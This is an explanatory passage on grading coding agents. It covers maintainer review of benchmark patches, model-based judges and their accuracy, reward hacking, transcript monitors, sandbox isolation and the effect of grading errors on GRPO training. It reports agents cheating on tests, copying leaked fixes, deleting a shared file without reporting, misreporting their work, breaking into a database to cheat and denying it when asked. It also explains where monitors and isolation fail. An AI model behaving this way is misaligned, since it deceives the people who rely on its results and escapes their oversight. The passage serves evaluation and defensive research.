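In an appendix, METR reports that the gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so part of the variation may come from the reviewers' individual standards.

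### Correctness or code quality

The maintainers could refuse a patch because it didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, for example verbose or against the project's conventions. The first two reasons concern correctness and would make the test result a false positive in the strict sense. METR charts the reasons separately for each model but doesn't state how much of the overall gap each reason explains. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR described functional errors as "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections.

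The other audits of SWE-bench Verified allow a rough estimate of how many refusals are due to incorrect behaviour. TestJack refuted 7.6% of passing patches, and Wang and colleagues estimated that about 11% were wrong. If the same rates applied to METR's patches, and maintainers would refuse about half of all passing patches, then incorrect behaviour would account for 15 to 22% of the refusals and code quality for most of the rest. The share due to incorrect behaviour could well be higher, since the patches came from different agents and both audits can miss errors that a maintainer would notice. METR's 2025 study also suggests that quality problems are more common than incorrect behaviour, but only four of its patches passed the tests. Of those, one had a fault in its core function, three had inadequate documentation and all four had too few tests.

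The mix of problems also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional errors among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

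METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. METR also hadn't tried hard to improve the agents' performance, and expects that better prompts could fix many of the problems with style and project standards. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones might do better.

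The review conditions were also unusual. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks on these old versions of the code, but they knew the patches had passed a test-based grader. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which made the comparison more favorable to the agents.

Maintainers' decisions are an imperfect measure of correctness. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Nine brought no significant improvement or made the main workload slower, and nearly half changed the software's behaviour on inputs their tests didn't cover.

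## How model-based graders score rollouts, and how accurate they are

METR's maintainers rejected some patches that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A model judge can look for such faults, which tests usually miss. Developers also use judges when no tests exist or when running tests on every rollout would cost too much.

### What goes into a judge and what comes out

| Design | What the judge receives | What it returns |
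|---|---|---|
| Judge with a rubric | The task, the work and a list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion, which a formula combines into a score |
| Judge with a reference solution | The task, the work and a known good answer | A match, or a degree of similarity |
| Pairwise comparison | The task and two rollouts | The better rollout |
| Trained scorer | The task and a rollout or patch | A number, often the estimated probability that the work is correct |
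| Agentic judge | The task, the work and tools to run it | A verdict, sometimes with evidence |

For the scikit-learn task in which HuberRegressor crashed on true/false values, a rubric might ask whether the patch converts those values to numbers and whether it leaves other models unchanged. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each dimension of quality. It also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown", because a judge forced to choose without enough information may make something up. Judges will rarely disagree about whether a patch edits a particular function, but they can interpret a vaguer criterion such as "the code is clean" in many ways.

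A reference solution makes grading easier, since the judge only has to compare two pieces of work. But the judge may mark down a correct patch for solving the problem differently, as an overly strict test does.

Pairwise comparison doesn't require the model judge to apply a consistent scale. However, comparing every pair of 16 rollouts takes 120 judgements, while scoring each rollout separately takes 16, and the top-ranked rollout is still a failure if all 16 failed.

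Developers can train a model to score patches by showing it many examples labelled with whether they passed the tests. A common version answers yes or no to whether a patch is correct, and the score is the probability it assigns to "yes". Once trained, the model doesn't need tests to score a patch, but it can reproduce errors in the tests that supplied its labels.

An agentic judge can test the work by using it, while a judge that sees only the code and a screenshot can't be sure that a menu opens. *The Verification Horizon* describes a simple agentic judge for web pages. A model reads the page's structure and writes a list of clicks, scrolls and keystrokes that should test the requested features. A program carries these out in a real browser and records what happens, and a judge scores the recording and the source code against a rubric. Unlike a full agent, the model plans every action before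 the first click. This takes less computation than choosing actions one at a time, but the model can't react if the page does something unexpected.

### A rubric from an agent that has read the repository

Rubric criteria tend to be vague when their writer has read only the issue. For *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, therefore had an agent explore the repository before writing the rubric.

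Their agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, has up to 30 turns to search and read the code. It can't see the hidden tests or the reference solution. It then writes between 13 and 26 criteria in four groups, which cover whether the patch:

- edits only what it needs to
- does what the issue asks
- avoids cheating, such as weakening existing tests
- should behave correctly when it runs.

Each criterion has a weight *w* from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). GPT-5 reads the patch and gives each criterion a mark *s* of 1 or 0, without running any code. The patch's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets:

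$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If the weights add up to 40 and the patch misses one criterion of weight 2, it scores 0.95.

To test the method, the researchers had two Qwen models write 16 patches for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each grading method picked the patch it scored highest for each task, and the benchmark's hidden tests determined whether that patch counted as correct.

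| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Judge that sees only the issue and the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written by an agent | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubrics did best but closed only about 60% of the gap between random and perfect choice. They were also the cheapest of the three methods that use an agent. Writing a rubric and grading 16 patches cost $0.29 per task, compared with $0.52 for writing and running tests. The rubrics' lead over the plain judge is modest relative to the standard error of about 2 points on each score. However, the comparison is more precise than those errors suggest because all the methods chose from the same patches.

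When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics from the issue alone, the result fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B's patches and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder's. The smaller drop could be due to chance. In one task, the rubric written from the issue alone asks for a change to whichever file implements a keyboard feature, while the agent that had searched the repository named the class KeyboardTransform in transforms.py.

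The specific version is easier to grade, but it will fail a correct patch that fixes the problem somewhere else. This seems to happen in practice, as the human reference solutions averaged only 0.82 under Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics and repeatedly lost marks on criteria about where to make edits. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing patches than for measuring how correct a single patch is. About 89% of the time, a randomly chosen patch that passed the tests outscored a randomly chosen one that failed.

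Some of the disagreements with the tests may be due to flaws in the tests. In a sample of 100 tasks, the researchers looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5 reviewed the criteria these patches had failed and rated 54% of them useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. It rated the other 46% redundant, too specific or otherwise unhelpful. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so this isn't an independent check.

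The choice of rubric writer mattered more than the choice of judge. Using Qwen3-32B instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the rubrics lowered the result for Qwen3-Coder's patches from 54% to about 43%. Replacing GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the judge lowered it by only 1.6 points.

### A judge that has to find a failing input

In that experiment, GPT-5 could fail a patch without showing that anything was wrong with it. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng and colleagues trained a judge called ARBITER to support its rejections with evidence. ARBITER grades solutions to competitive programming problems, given only the problem statement, the program and a sandbox for running code. It returns a verdict and a written diagnosis. If it rejects a program for any reason other than a compilation failure, it also supplies a short script that prints an input on which the program should fail. A separate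 system then checks that the problem's rules allow this input and compares the program with a reference solution.

Rewarding the model only for its verdict didn't work. In the training data, 85% of the programs were wrong, so the model could earn a high reward by rejecting nearly everything. In a trial run, its reward rose while its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. It also nearly stopped testing programs, as its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to fewer than one.

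Deng and colleagues then moved most of the reward to the failing input:

| When the program is wrong | Reward |
|---|---|
| ARBITER rejects it | 0.05 |
| The script runs | 0.05 |
| The script prints a legal input | 0.10 |
| The program fails on that input | 0.75 |
| ARBITER names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

Accepting a correct program earns the full 1.00 even with no evidence, because no single input can prove a program correct. ARBITER's acceptances can therefore still be guesses.

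The researchers also tried subtracting 0.5 whenever ARBITER accepted a wrong program. On harder problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but ARBITER accepted fewer of the correct programs, 62.9% instead of 76.7%. The final version omits the penalty, though a developer more worried about accepting wrong programs might keep it.

Training raised ARBITER's accuracy from 71.4% to 87.4% on 900 programs for problems from the 2026 USACO contests, a US programming competition. Two-thirds of those programs are wrong, so a judge that rejected every program would score 66.7%, only slightly below the untrained model. Across two benchmarks, training also raised the share of wrong programs for which ARBITER found a valid failing input from 40.6% to 62.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 found one for 75.7% without any tools, so ARBITER's advantage is mainly its small size.

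Three competitive programmers checked 400 of ARBITER's diagnoses. ARBITER had found a valid failing input for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the incorrect or empty ones. A failing input is therefore a good sign that the diagnosis is correct, though it doesn't prove every statement in it.

The method depends on precise rules for which inputs are legal and which outputs are correct. Deng and colleagues had experienced programmers write a validator for each USACO problem. Repository issues rarely include such precise rules, so TestJack needs its second agent to decide whether a failed test is fair.

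### Several verdicts on the same work

Developers often run a model judge on the same rollout several times and take the majority verdict. If each verdict were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. But verdicts from the same model aren't independent, because a model that misinterprets the code once will probably do so again.

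Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 100 rubric criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by Qwen3-32B, five times each. GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times for 98 of the Claude criteria and 91 of the Qwen criteria. Voting across the five grades could therefore change very few of these verdicts, whether they were right or wrong.

The Qwen team tested voting on a judge that reviews training tasks instead of rollouts. The team measured the judge's agreement with human labels by F1 score, which combines the share of its positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. When the judge assessed whether a task's tests match its instruction, going from three votes to five raised F1 from 75.0 to 78.4. Three votes with worked examples and the reference solution reached 81.2. When the judge assessed whether the instruction is clear, the same additions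 lowered F1 from 93.8 to 90.8. Extra information can help more than extra votes, but developers need to check its effect on each question separately.

ARBITER did slightly better when it judged each program more than once. In one experiment, it judged 64 programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and the researchers picked one at random from those with the most "accepted" verdicts. The chosen program was correct 82.6% of the time with one verdict per program and 84.6% with eight. Picking at random from all 64 would have given 66.2%, and always picking a correct program when there was one would have given 86.3%. When a grader instead searches for an input that makes a program fail, one valid input is enough to reject the program, however many other attempts found nothing.

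### Measuring agreement with people

Evaluators measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with those of people who grade a sample of the same work. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI systems that act in physical environments, compared five model judges with labels from two experts, who scored 400 responses independently and then settled their disagreements. The experts passed 193 responses, so a judge that gave every response the same verdict would have matched them about half the time.

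Suppose a judge and a person each grade 100 rollouts:

| | Person passes | Person fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 34 | 10 |
| **Judge fails** | 6 | 50 |

They agree on 84 rollouts, but some of this agreement would occur by chance. The judge passes 44% of the rollouts and the person 40%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a rollout 0.44 × 0.40 = 17.6% of the time and both would fail it 0.56 × 0.60 = 33.6% of the time, for a total of 51.2%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, exceeds the chance agreement, *p*ₑ, as a share of the most it could:

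$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.512}{1 - 0.512} \approx 0.67$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Kappa treats false passes and false rejections alike, so evaluators should also look at the counts. Of the 44 rollouts that the judge passed, 10 were wrong (23%), which matters to developers who want to train on them. The judge also rejected 6 of the 40 good rollouts (15%). These errors partly cancel out in the overall pass rate, which is only 4 points too high.

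Raw agreement can be misleading when almost everything passes. For *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask before acting, two people reviewed 200 tool calls. They agreed on whether the call was correct 95.5% of the time, but kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.17. The first reviewer marked 197 calls correct and none incorrect, while the second marked 192 correct and eight incorrect, so chance alone would produce about 94.6% agreement. A model judge has no clear standard to meet if people can't agree on what counts as correct. Here, the reviewers had different ideas of how to treat an agent that substitutes a safer action, and the researchers decided not to rely on the label.

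In *Before You Continue* (2026), which tests whether AI assistants recognise urgent dangers, two judges agreed on 95.2% of 986 responses. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.90 because chance agreement was only about 50%. The judges could still make the same mistakes, and *Before You Continue* notes that annotators need to inspect even the responses the judges agree on.

A judge can also be less accurate than giving every output the same label. In a small pilot for *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a judge matched the author's safety-risk labels for 72.2% of 54 outputs. Labelling every output as safe would have matched 79.6%. The judge matched none of the author's labels on the 11 risky outputs.

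A judge's error rates may change from one set of rollouts to another. Even if they don't, a pass is less reliable when fewer of the rollouts are good. Suppose the judge in the worked example grades a harder set, where only 5% of the rollouts are good. If it still accepts 85% of good rollouts and 17% of bad ones, it still agrees with the person about 83% of the time, but kappa falls to 0.28 and nearly four in five of the rollouts it passes are bad. Evaluators should therefore check a judge on the kind of rollouts it will actually grade.

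### Ranking models and judging single rollouts

The Qwen team had a rubric judge grade eight models on 671 web-development tasks and compared the results with human annotations. The judge read the source code and screenshots and worked through a checklist of about 26 items per task. It ranked the models much as the human annotators did, but it often disagreed with the annotators about which of two models had done better on a particular task. The ranges in the table cover results from a default prompt and a stricter one.

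| Judge | Rank correlation with people | Agreement on single comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.81 | 40.4–41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.905 | 34.2–36.1% |

A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The agreement figures come from 15,698 comparisons. If every comparison had a winner, guessing would match people half the time, so the figures probably include ties as a third result.

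Both results can be true because errors average out over many tasks. For example, a judge that prefers the better of two models on only 55% of tasks would be little better than a coin toss on any single task. If its errors are independent, it would still have a more than 99% chance of preferring the better model on most of 671 tasks.

The high rank correlation supports using the judge to compare models over hundreds of tasks. It doesn't justify trusting the judge to choose between two versions of a page or decide which of two rollouts deserves a higher reward, because agreement on single comparisons is low. The judge's scores also aren't an absolute measure of quality, since the stricter prompt lowered them without changing the ranking.

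Qwen3.6-Max ranked the eight models slightly better than Qwen3.7-Plus did, but it did worse on single comparisons. The team's reported values for Kendall's correlation, which counts correctly ordered pairs, imply that Qwen3.6-Max put 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as people did, and Qwen3.7-Plus put 24.

### Length, order and authorship

Averaging removes errors that are random, but not a preference that affects every verdict in the same way.

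Length often misleads model judges, since longer work can look more thorough. When the Qwen team trained models with judges that were given only static material, such as source code and screenshots, the models wrote more and more styling and scripting code, which raised their scores. With a judge that tried pages out in a browser, output length stayed stable and the models scored higher on test tasks. Checking what the code does seems to work better than telling a judge to ignore the code's length.

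An agent's written reasoning about its own work may also unduly influence a judge's verdict. Raghavendra and colleagues warn of this, citing the research on R2E-Gym, and therefore gave their judges only the issue, the patch and any rubric or other aid, leaving out the rest of the transcript. This works for judging a patch, but a judge needs the transcript to check whether a customer-service agent asked for confirmation.

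When a judge compares two rollouts, their order can affect the verdict. An evaluator can measure this effect by showing the judge every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. If the judge picks whichever rollout comes first both times, the order decided the verdict, and the evaluator can count the pair as a tie. Scoring each rollout separately avoids the problem, but the judge then has to apply a consistent scale.

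Judges may also favour work by their own model. This is hard to measure, because that work may deserve its high scores. In the pilot for *Adversarial Pragmatics*, the judge had produced 18 of the 54 outputs it graded. The pilot also tried three judge models, but they differed in size and in how well they followed instructions, so the comparison couldn't isolate any favouritism. Raghavendra and colleagues' main experiment avoids the issue, because Qwen models wrote the patches and GPT-5 graded them using rubrics written by Claude.

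### Judging research proposals

Where no test exists, people's opinions may be the only standard available, and experts often disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies this problem with a benchmark that measures how often a model prefers the same AI safety research proposal as experienced researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, estimated agreement between researchers was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, it was 68% for preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

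The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so it may have done little better than guessing. Almost all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50% despite being among the best models on general agent benchmarks, though Baig and colleagues caution that 92 pairs are too few to conclude firmly which model is better. The gap between 60% and 77% also applies only to pairs on which people held clear views. The researchers agreed much less on a typical pair.

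The 77% is also an estimate. Baig and colleagues calculated it by drawing a score for each proposal from researchers in the other discussion pair, so the two scores could come from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs of proposals for which one other researcher had scored both.

A commenter on a LessWrong forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Claude Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The models also had no equivalent of the discussions that improved agreement between people. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same research question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

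Also, a model that often disagrees with the researchers may still be choosing well, because the benchmark records only which proposals the researchers preferred, not which would have worked better in practice.

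## Agents that pass the tests by a forbidden route

In *reward hacking*, an agent gets a passing grade in a way the designers didn't intend, without doing the task. It might weaken a test, write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers, or find and submit the project's own fix. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term for this problem in training and refers to "task loopholes" in evaluations.

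*The Verification Horizon* classes reward hacking as a special case of a false positive. In an ordinary false positive, the agent makes a mistake that the tests happen to miss, like the seaborn patch that failed when only one input had missing values. In reward hacking, the agent actively exploits a weakness to get the pass. The label fits awkwardly when the agent has copied the project's real fix, because the code is then correct. The error lies in concluding from the pass that the agent can fix such bugs. All four of these patches would pass:

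| | Correct code | Wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| **Worked out by the agent** | A genuine fix | An honest mistake that the tests miss |
| **Obtained by a forbidden route** | A copy of the published fix | A fake, such as a table of expected answers |

A copy of the published fix may satisfy someone who only wants the bug fixed, but it is much less useful to a developer measuring or training an agent, because new bugs have no published fix to copy.

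Researchers disagree about which routes to forbid. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) treats reproducing a fix remembered from training as honest, while *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) lists training memory among the shortcuts. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a borderline case from Poolside, the AI company where they work. An agent working on an image-rendering task searched for similar problems and found a small published program that inspired its solution but wasn't the answer. They decline to call this cheating outright, because relating a problem to ones already solved is a key engineering skill.

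METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes much clearer cases, in which models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code. The models disavowed such strategies when asked about them, so they hadn't simply misunderstood what users wanted.

### The same patch by two routes

Suppose one agent traces the HuberRegressor crash through scikit-learn's code and writes a fix, while another finds the developers' merged change and copies it. If the patches are identical, only the transcripts differ, so a grader that runs the ten tests and checks only the outcome gives both agents the same score.

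More thorough tests can't catch an agent that copies the reference solution. Benchmark builders check that the reference solution passes every test, so a copy of it will pass too. Overly strict tests even give the copy an advantage, because they can fail an independent fix that uses a different function name.

Extra tests have a better chance of exposing faked solutions. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) set up programming tasks in which agents could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. They compared held-out tests, a model judge and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases, but the held-out tests improved detection only minimally.

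Sometimes developers notice reward hacking only because a score looks too good. In one of Poolside's training runs, the SWE-Bench Pro score jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, with no matching gain on other benchmarks. Adams and colleagues found that the task environments still contained project history from after the fix, and the agent was looking up the answers there.

### Seven behaviours in the Qwen team's rollouts

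The Qwen team had already closed some of these routes in its own training environments by removing commits made after the target change and cutting network access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then looked for seven behaviours in rollouts by the model Qwen-Turbo, which passed 60.0% of the time overall.

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
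| Searching the repository's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Choosing a patch by reasoning about the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Changing how the tests run | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up information about the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Changing the tests or their expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Five of the behaviours are associated with a below-average pass rate. The Qwen team interprets this as a sign that hardening the environments made those shortcuts less rewarding. That may be right, but agents probably also try shortcuts more often when they are stuck, and those attempts would fail more often than average even if the shortcuts helped. The figures pool all tasks, so they can't be used to separate the two explanations.

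Agents that retrieved a solution had a pass rate 12 percentage points above average. If agents do this mainly on hard tasks, it helps them by more than 12 points. Retrieval was rare, so only about 5% of all passes involved it.

The frequencies cover behaviours the team calls "hacking-susceptible", so they aren't rates of cheating. Some of the team's examples look like ordinary engineering. In one, an agent working on Django noted that it didn't have to change the tests, so it created a separate file to reproduce the bug. The review labelled this as tampering because the file was in the test folder. Developers also often search a project's history, and Gui counts routine browsing of it as honest.

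### Training with a monitor

Developers can't anticipate every shortcut before training starts. The Qwen team therefore added a monitor that checks each transcript during training against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request online. If a rollout matches a high-risk pattern, a penalty lowers its reward. Periodically, a reviewing agent samples recent rollouts, prioritizing those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team adds any recurring new shortcut to the list.

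The table compares Qwen-Turbo trained with and without the monitor. A clean pass is one that didn't trigger the monitor, and the last column is the sum of clean and flagged passes.

| Benchmark | Clean passes | Flagged passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
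| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.2% → 60.5% | 28.6% → 0.6% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the monitor that defines a clean pass was also used in training. A model that loses reward for triggering the monitor will learn not to trigger it. It could work out the fixes or use a shortcut that isn't on the monitor's list, and both would count as clean passes.

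Some of the flagged passes may also have been false alarms, in which the agent read the project's history but solved the task honestly. If so, the model trained without the monitor had more honest passes than the table shows, and part of the apparent gain came from dropping the harmless habit of reading the history.

The team reports no independent check of the monitor, such as having people read a sample of clean passes. Still, undetected shortcuts probably don't explain the whole gain. To do so, they would have to make up a third of the clean passes after monitored training, and the reviewing agent was looking for new shortcuts among passing rollouts.

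A more direct test is to remove the answers and see how the score changes. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, did this by sealing the repositories' history and blocking most network access. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, so the restrictions themselves don't seem to make the tasks much harder.

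Jain also had an agent audit 731 of Opus 4.8's rollouts from before the restrictions, without telling it which had passed. The model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the passing rollouts, or about 55 of its 87.1 points. If it had been unable to solve any of those tasks on its own, the restrictions would have lowered its score to about 32%. Its score fell only to 73.0%, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix.

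This makes the Qwen result more believable. The clean passes gained with the monitor equal 71% of the flagged passes without it, which is close to Opus 4.8's three-quarters. The models and methods differ, so the match could be a coincidence. Running both versions of Qwen-Turbo in a sealed environment would be a much better test.

### How often current agents cheat

Gui studied whether agents look for an answer even when there is none to find. The 20 hard tasks came from three large software projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM) and were taken from a private collection that shares no tasks with the main public benchmarks. The environment had no network access or later version history, and agents could read the code but not change it. Eight models from five Chinese developers attempted each task three times.

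Nearly every model searched for the answer on at least some tasks. The searches went as far as the repository's internal storage and the rest of the machine. Only two tasks had no searches, and both seem to be among the easiest: correcting a malformed email address and adding a missing file type. On a harder task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the copied repository. It searched the history, the network and the disk before going back to the task.

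These are attempts, not successful cheats. Gui argues that the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. Poolside found that such leaks occur and that agents use them, but Gui didn't compare models trained with and without leaks.

Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested as a baseline, almost never cheated. It inspected installed packages only in a task about a build failure, where that is normal work. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. In Cursor's audit, however, the same model retrieved the fix in 63% of its passes. The two studies used different tasks, instructions and network rules, and Jain found that telling a model to work without stopping increased its attempts to cheat. A low rate of cheating in one environment therefore doesn't show that the rate will be low in another.

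Cheating rates also differ widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

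Gray Swan's definition covers more than fooling a test suite. In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. The scenarios are also artificial, so the rates are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often agents cheat in everyday work.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) analysed 8,600 real coding sessions. In a public dataset, agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions, and seriously oversold their success in 1.8%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. In sessions from Transluce, the research organisation that did the study, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%.

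Cheating seems to be more common on cybersecurity benchmarks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating when the prompt didn't forbid it. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five models it tested on such tasks, and that most didn't admit it when asked.

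### What isolation can and can't prevent

Removing later history stops an agent from finding the fix in the repository. Cursor replaced the whole history with a single commit and restored the original only for scoring. This removes every later commit, but also the older history that a human developer would use. Removing only the later commits keeps the older history, but benchmark builders can miss some. Adams and colleagues found leaks in several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Multilingual, where markers for later versions could still reveal solutions.

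Other files on the machine can contain clues. In one of Jain's examples, an agent couldn't reproduce a bug because the installed copy of the program was newer than the fix. It inferred that someone had already solved the problem, which pushed it towards looking for the solution.

Cutting network access removes a much larger source of answers, but partial blocks are less reliable. When Poolside removed the later history, agents looked for the fixes on GitHub, and when it blocked GitHub, they tried web archives and package registries, the sites that distribute software libraries. Many tasks need the network to install software or download data, so a complete block isn't always possible. Cursor still allowed access to package registries, so its restricted scores could include some fixes that agents looked up.

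Even with a complete block on web access, a model can still use what it remembers from training, and evaluators can't measure how well it uses the web. An agent may also get past the block. Zhang cites an internal OpenAI agent that broke into a production database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

Restoring the original test files before grading undoes any changes the agent made to them. The grader also has to restore the files that determine which tests run and what results are expected. But code in the agent's patch that recognizes the test inputs will still pass, because restoring these files doesn't remove it.

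*Sandman* goes further by grading in a fresh copy of the environment, outside the agent's reach. The tests still have to run the agent's code, so the grader should treat that code as untrusted and record the score where the code can't alter it. This approach is harder to use when the outcome is a running server or a whole computer, because the grader has to inspect a system that the agent controlled. It also doesn't catch a copied fix, which will pass in a fresh environment just as it would in the original.

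Designers can search for these weaknesses before release. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this with an automated auditor in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*

Telling agents what counts as cheating is easy and often works well. *Shortcutting the Fix* reports that instructions to write an original solution drastically reduced shortcuts in three open-weight models and had little effect on their ability to solve problems. In the cybersecurity experiment, the strictest prompt reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more with the prompt than without it, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the evaluation system. Adams and colleagues add that an explicit rule makes it fair to penalize an agent for breaking it.

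Instructions can also encourage cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents working in teams that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Sharing work between agents is another risk, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat.

Transcript monitoring can catch a copied fix that isolation failed to prevent, but a monitor designed around known shortcuts will miss new ones, so Poolside also has people and agents review samples of rollouts. Monitors also misjudge familiar behaviour. The panels of model judges in *Shortcutting the Fix* agreed with people 87.8% of the time. If 5% of rollouts involve cheating, and a monitor misjudges 12% of those and 12% of the honest ones, then 72% of the rollouts it flags are honest, and a training penalty would fall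 mostly on legitimate work.

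## What grading errors do to an agent trained on them

The damage a wrong grade in training does to the agent's later behavior depends partly on how the other rollouts of the same task scored. If half of them deserve to pass, one false positive makes little difference, but on a task the agent almost never solves, a false positive may be the only thing it learns from.

### From scores to a changed model

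Many developers train their models with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) or a close variant. The model attempts a task several times, and the grader gives each rollout a reward $r_i$. GRPO converts this into an *advantage*, which measures how well the rollout did compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A positive advantage makes the actions in a rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. For a group of *G* rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_G$, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the change to the model's weights *θ* as

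$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

Here *η* is the learning rate, and the gradient is the direction to move the weights to make rollout $y_i$ more likely. In this basic form, every action in the rollout gets the same advantage.

Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times and two rollouts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.58. The table shows how a single grading error changes these numbers.

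| Group of eight | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct, no grading errors | +1.73 | | | −0.58 |
| Two correct, one false positive | +1.29 | | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Two correct, one false negative | +2.65 | −0.38 | | −0.38 |
| None correct, one false positive | | | +2.65 | −0.38 |

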